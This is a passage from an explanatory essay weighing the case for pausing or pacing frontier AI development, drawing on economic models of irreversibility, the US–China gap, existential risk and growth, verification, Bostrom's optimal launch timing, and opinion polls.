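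Amodei opposed the pause proposed in 2023, arguing that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. But supporters of the pause also wanted time for work that could start without powerful models. Their letter called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, independent audits, liability rules and public money for safety research. Congress was still debating several of these measures at the end of 2026. Six months would not have been enough to finish this work, though. The European Union took about three years to agree on its AI Act.

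The dispute over 2023 is partly about whether findings from weak AI models still apply to strong ones. In Gan's models, the best time for a pause also depends on this.

### Laws, jobs and public debate

Supporters of slowing down also argue that society can absorb only so much change at once. In Anthropic's June plan, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. In four years, AI models went from barely programming to doing most of the programming at the leading developers. American officials spent about as long trying to decide which cyber incidents companies must report.

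Slower AI development would also give workers more time to retrain and schools more time to change what they teach. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports productivity gains of 14% to 50% and a 20% fall in entry-level jobs.

Slowing AI development would probably protect jobs less than its supporters hope, because employers are still learning to use current models and would probably go on adopting them for years even if nobody trained another one. It would help regulators more, because laws such as the SAFE AI Act would be less out of date by the time they took effect.

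Politicians might also waste the time gained by slowing development. The White House took little interest in testing models until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed it, and without such a shock, a legislature given two more years may put off acting until they are over.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Waiting is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent and better information is expected. Some decisions about AI are permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, for example, cannot get the copies back, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as $200.

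Suppose there is a 90% chance that Heron, the imaginary bug-fixing model, is safe. Releasing a safe Heron is worth 100, but releasing a dangerous one does 500 of damage. Immediate release is then worth 40 on average (90 − 50). If a three-month wait would reveal whether Heron is safe but lower the value of a safe Heron to 90, waiting is worth 81 on average (90% of 90), because the developer would release Heron only if it were safe. But if the developer could recall a dangerous Heron after only 20 of damage, immediate release would be worth 88 (90 − 2), which is better than waiting.

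The developer must also learn something from the wait. If it learns nothing in three months and releases Heron anyway, the value falls to 31. Current tests often miss dangers, so the value of waiting depends on how much the tests can improve.

### Benefits that arrive later

A delay can also be irreversible for people who die before a treatment arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in a 2023 manifesto, calling deaths that result from holding AI back a form of murder.

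If AI could prevent one death in ten, each month of delay would lead to about half a million more deaths. This estimate assumes that delaying a model by a month also delays medicine by a month. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Scientists could also keep using existing models during a slowdown. For both reasons, delay would do less harm than the estimate implies, but it would still do some. The "drug lag" of the 1970s is a reminder that people who miss out on a treatment are easy to overlook.

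Faster economic growth is another benefit. How much risk it justifies depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion, *θ*. If *θ* is above one, even unlimited wealth has only limited value, and the planner in the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow. If *θ* is one or less, the planner accepts much more risk, and more still when growth is faster. Economists often estimate *θ* to be above one, so growth by itself seems a weak reason to accept much risk of extinction, though longer life may be a stronger one.

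### Whether rivals would catch up

If American developers slowed down alone, China could take the lead. Estimates of the current gap vary. According to Epoch AI, a research group, every frontier model from 2023 to late 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Caixin Global reported in April 2026 that the Stanford index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in performance. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. Both kinds of estimate could be right, because a few percentage points on a difficult test can represent months of work.

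In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares its results with those of the leading American models. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but an independent index also ranked Kimi K3 third, behind the same two models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

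The gap may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, and American developers have stronger unreleased ones.

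Supporters of a slowdown reply that it would slow China too, because Chinese developers copy or steal from the leaders. How much it would slow China depends on how much they copy. If American developers started seven months ahead and worked at half speed for a year, they would make only six months' worth of progress.

| How Chinese developers advance | Their progress in the year | American lead afterwards |
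|---|---|---|
| Only by copying | 6 months' worth | 7 months |
| Half by copying, half by their own research | 9 months' worth | 4 months |
| Only by their own research, at full speed | 12 months' worth | 1 month |

The fairly steady gap since 2023 is consistent with copying, but it would look much the same if two independent groups advanced at the same speed. The recent restrictions are better evidence, because if losing access to American models and chips would set Chinese developers back, they must depend on them to some extent. But the restrictions on chips and distillation came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing models to copy. Kimi K3 also did better than the leading American models on some tests, which is difficult to do by copying alone.

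Something like the middle case seems most likely, though nobody has measured it. The United States could then develop AI at half speed for one year without losing its lead, but not for several. Amodei therefore wants to combine pacing with strict chip export controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Developers could also slow copying by keeping their strongest models in-house, where competitors cannot distil them. They would still need to prevent theft, and the public would know less about what the models could do.

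### What builds up during a pause

Chips and ideas accumulate while training is on hold. In Gan's model, a lab that paused for a year would have four times as many chips when it resumed, and would pass through each stage twice as fast as without the pause. New versions of Heron that would have appeared every six months would instead appear every three, leaving half as much time to find the faults in each.

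Bostrom adds that people would have had less practice living with weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause would last until somebody could run a dangerous model on consumer hardware, where no regulator could find it.

Developers coming out of a pause would be catching up with the path they would otherwise have followed, not necessarily getting ahead of it. The danger is how fast they would catch up, which a regulator could limit by restricting research compute after the pause as well as during it. Developers might also buy fewer chips if they could not train new models, although they would still need many to serve customers. Pacing has an advantage over a complete pause because development continues, leaving less to catch up on.

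### Longer exposure to present dangers

A more surprising argument is that slower progress could increase the total risk of catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a model in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Doubling the speed of progress halves the total risk in this model, as with state risk in Gan's models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this kept happening, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

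In this model, humanity can survive in the long run only if technology eventually makes the world ever safer. If it does, faster development brings that safety sooner. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect greater safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for protection. The yearly risk can then rise at first and fall later, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself.

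The argument applies to technology as a whole, including vaccines and other protections, and speeding up AI alone could increase the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is (1 + *t*)^*k*/(1 + *t*)². The numerator represents dangerous technology, which grows faster when *k* is higher, and the denominator represents protection that improves on a fixed timetable. If *k* is 0.5, the total risk is 2, which gives a survival probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. If *k* is 1.5, the total risk is infinite and survival is impossible. Frontier AI resembles this example if Amodei is right that capabilities are advancing faster than safety work.

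Moving faster also does not reduce step risk, the danger that comes from each advance, and can increase it if many risky experiments happen at once. The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can have a limit but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against stopping permanently, but it does not show whether AI is now moving faster or slower than the safest rate.

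Greater wealth may not make countries safer if they fear one another. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive a country to build dangerous technology even if it is rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down could reduce risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough.

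They are more favourable to targeted safety work, provided it takes little away from broader progress. They cite an estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to at most 1.75%. They calculate that this would mean giving up about 0.06% of the world's consumption to remove about 5% of the risk. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still support a levy for risk mapping.

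### Checking that others comply

An agreement to slow down gives each side a reason to cheat, because a secret project could get ahead while everyone else waits. Amodei, who wants such an agreement with authoritarian governments, acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but would not show either side what the other was training.

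Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors visit their biggest AI centres. Inspectors can tell whether a large data centre is idle, but they cannot detect researchers devising better training methods, and a small secret project could achieve a lot. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a developer that secretly kept 5% of its capability compute running would advance at about 22% of full speed.

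Verification does not have to be perfect, however. A developer secretly working at 22% of full speed, starting seven months behind a paused leader, would need more than two and a half years to catch up. Employees and intelligence agencies would have a good chance of exposing the violation in that time. But if the two sides started level, the developer that cheated would take the lead at once.

Bostrom also worries about the political effects enforcement could have. A government might exempt its own military, which would shift AI work to more secretive organizations, or build a surveillance system that outlasted its purpose.

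### How long to wait

Bostrom models how long people should wait if somebody could launch superintelligence today. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have 40 years left on average. In the model, a failed launch would kill everyone. After a successful one, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they would live another 1,400 years on average.

If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching gives people a longer life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is more than 40 years, where *x* is the chance of failure. This holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

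When waiting makes the launch safer, the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the initial risk, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. People should wait for as long as safety work reduces the risk by more than their own chance of dying in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

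| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher initial risk justifies a longer wait. The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

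These waits end while the risk is still high. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to gamble on a risk of a few per cent, and worried that it would be rational for selfish decision-makers to accept even more.

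People alive today would choose different launch dates. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight months for someone with ten years left to live and just over three years for someone with sixty. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait.

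Counting future generations has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would use up only 0.001% of that time, so it would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of extinction by slightly more than 1 in 100,000. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003 and deliberately left this perspective out of the new paper.

That choice drew strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought it obvious that society should not make decisions by counting only existing people. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view and care relatively little about people in other countries. In another discussion of the paper, a defender suggested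 treating the interests of existing people as one part of a wider ethical view. That seems the best use of the model, since many people want the world to continue after them.

Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full use. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after that point, when researchers can study the real system and use its abilities, and then to slow as they solve the easier problems. By contrast, a pause at the start works best in Gan's main case, because that case assumes that early knowledge lasts and that every intermediate model is dangerous.

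A late pause also depends on someone being willing to stop when the reward is closest. In Bostrom's version with safety tests, a model's chance of failing a test equals its risk of catastrophe, so a model with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. A hurried developer could easily treat the first pass as proof of safety.

### Who wants what in late 2026

People who want "slower AI" can mean very different things.

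| Position | What it would mean | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may build superintelligence, at least until strict conditions are met | The Future of Life Institute; the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |
| Pause | Frontier research and development stops for a time | Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project |
| Pacing | Development continues, with limits on its speed | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman; Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea in September |
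| Acceleration | Capabilities advance as fast as possible | Marc Andreessen in 2023; Bostrom up to AGI, followed by a pause |

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban under a treaty of unlimited duration, but according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Other people are mainly concerned with who sets the pace of development. David Sacks opposes giving the government that power, whereas Karpf wants regulators to have it rather than AI companies.

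The American public seems to favour caution. In April 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said yes. The question gave no argument against a pause, which probably raised support.

Gallup offered a clearer choice in 2025. It found that 80% of people wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9% wanted capabilities developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question included a downside of keeping the rules, but it combined safety with data security and did not mention a pause. Neither question covered whether people would still want to slow down if it delayed a cure or let China take the lead,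 and both polls came before AI progress sped up in the summer of 2026.
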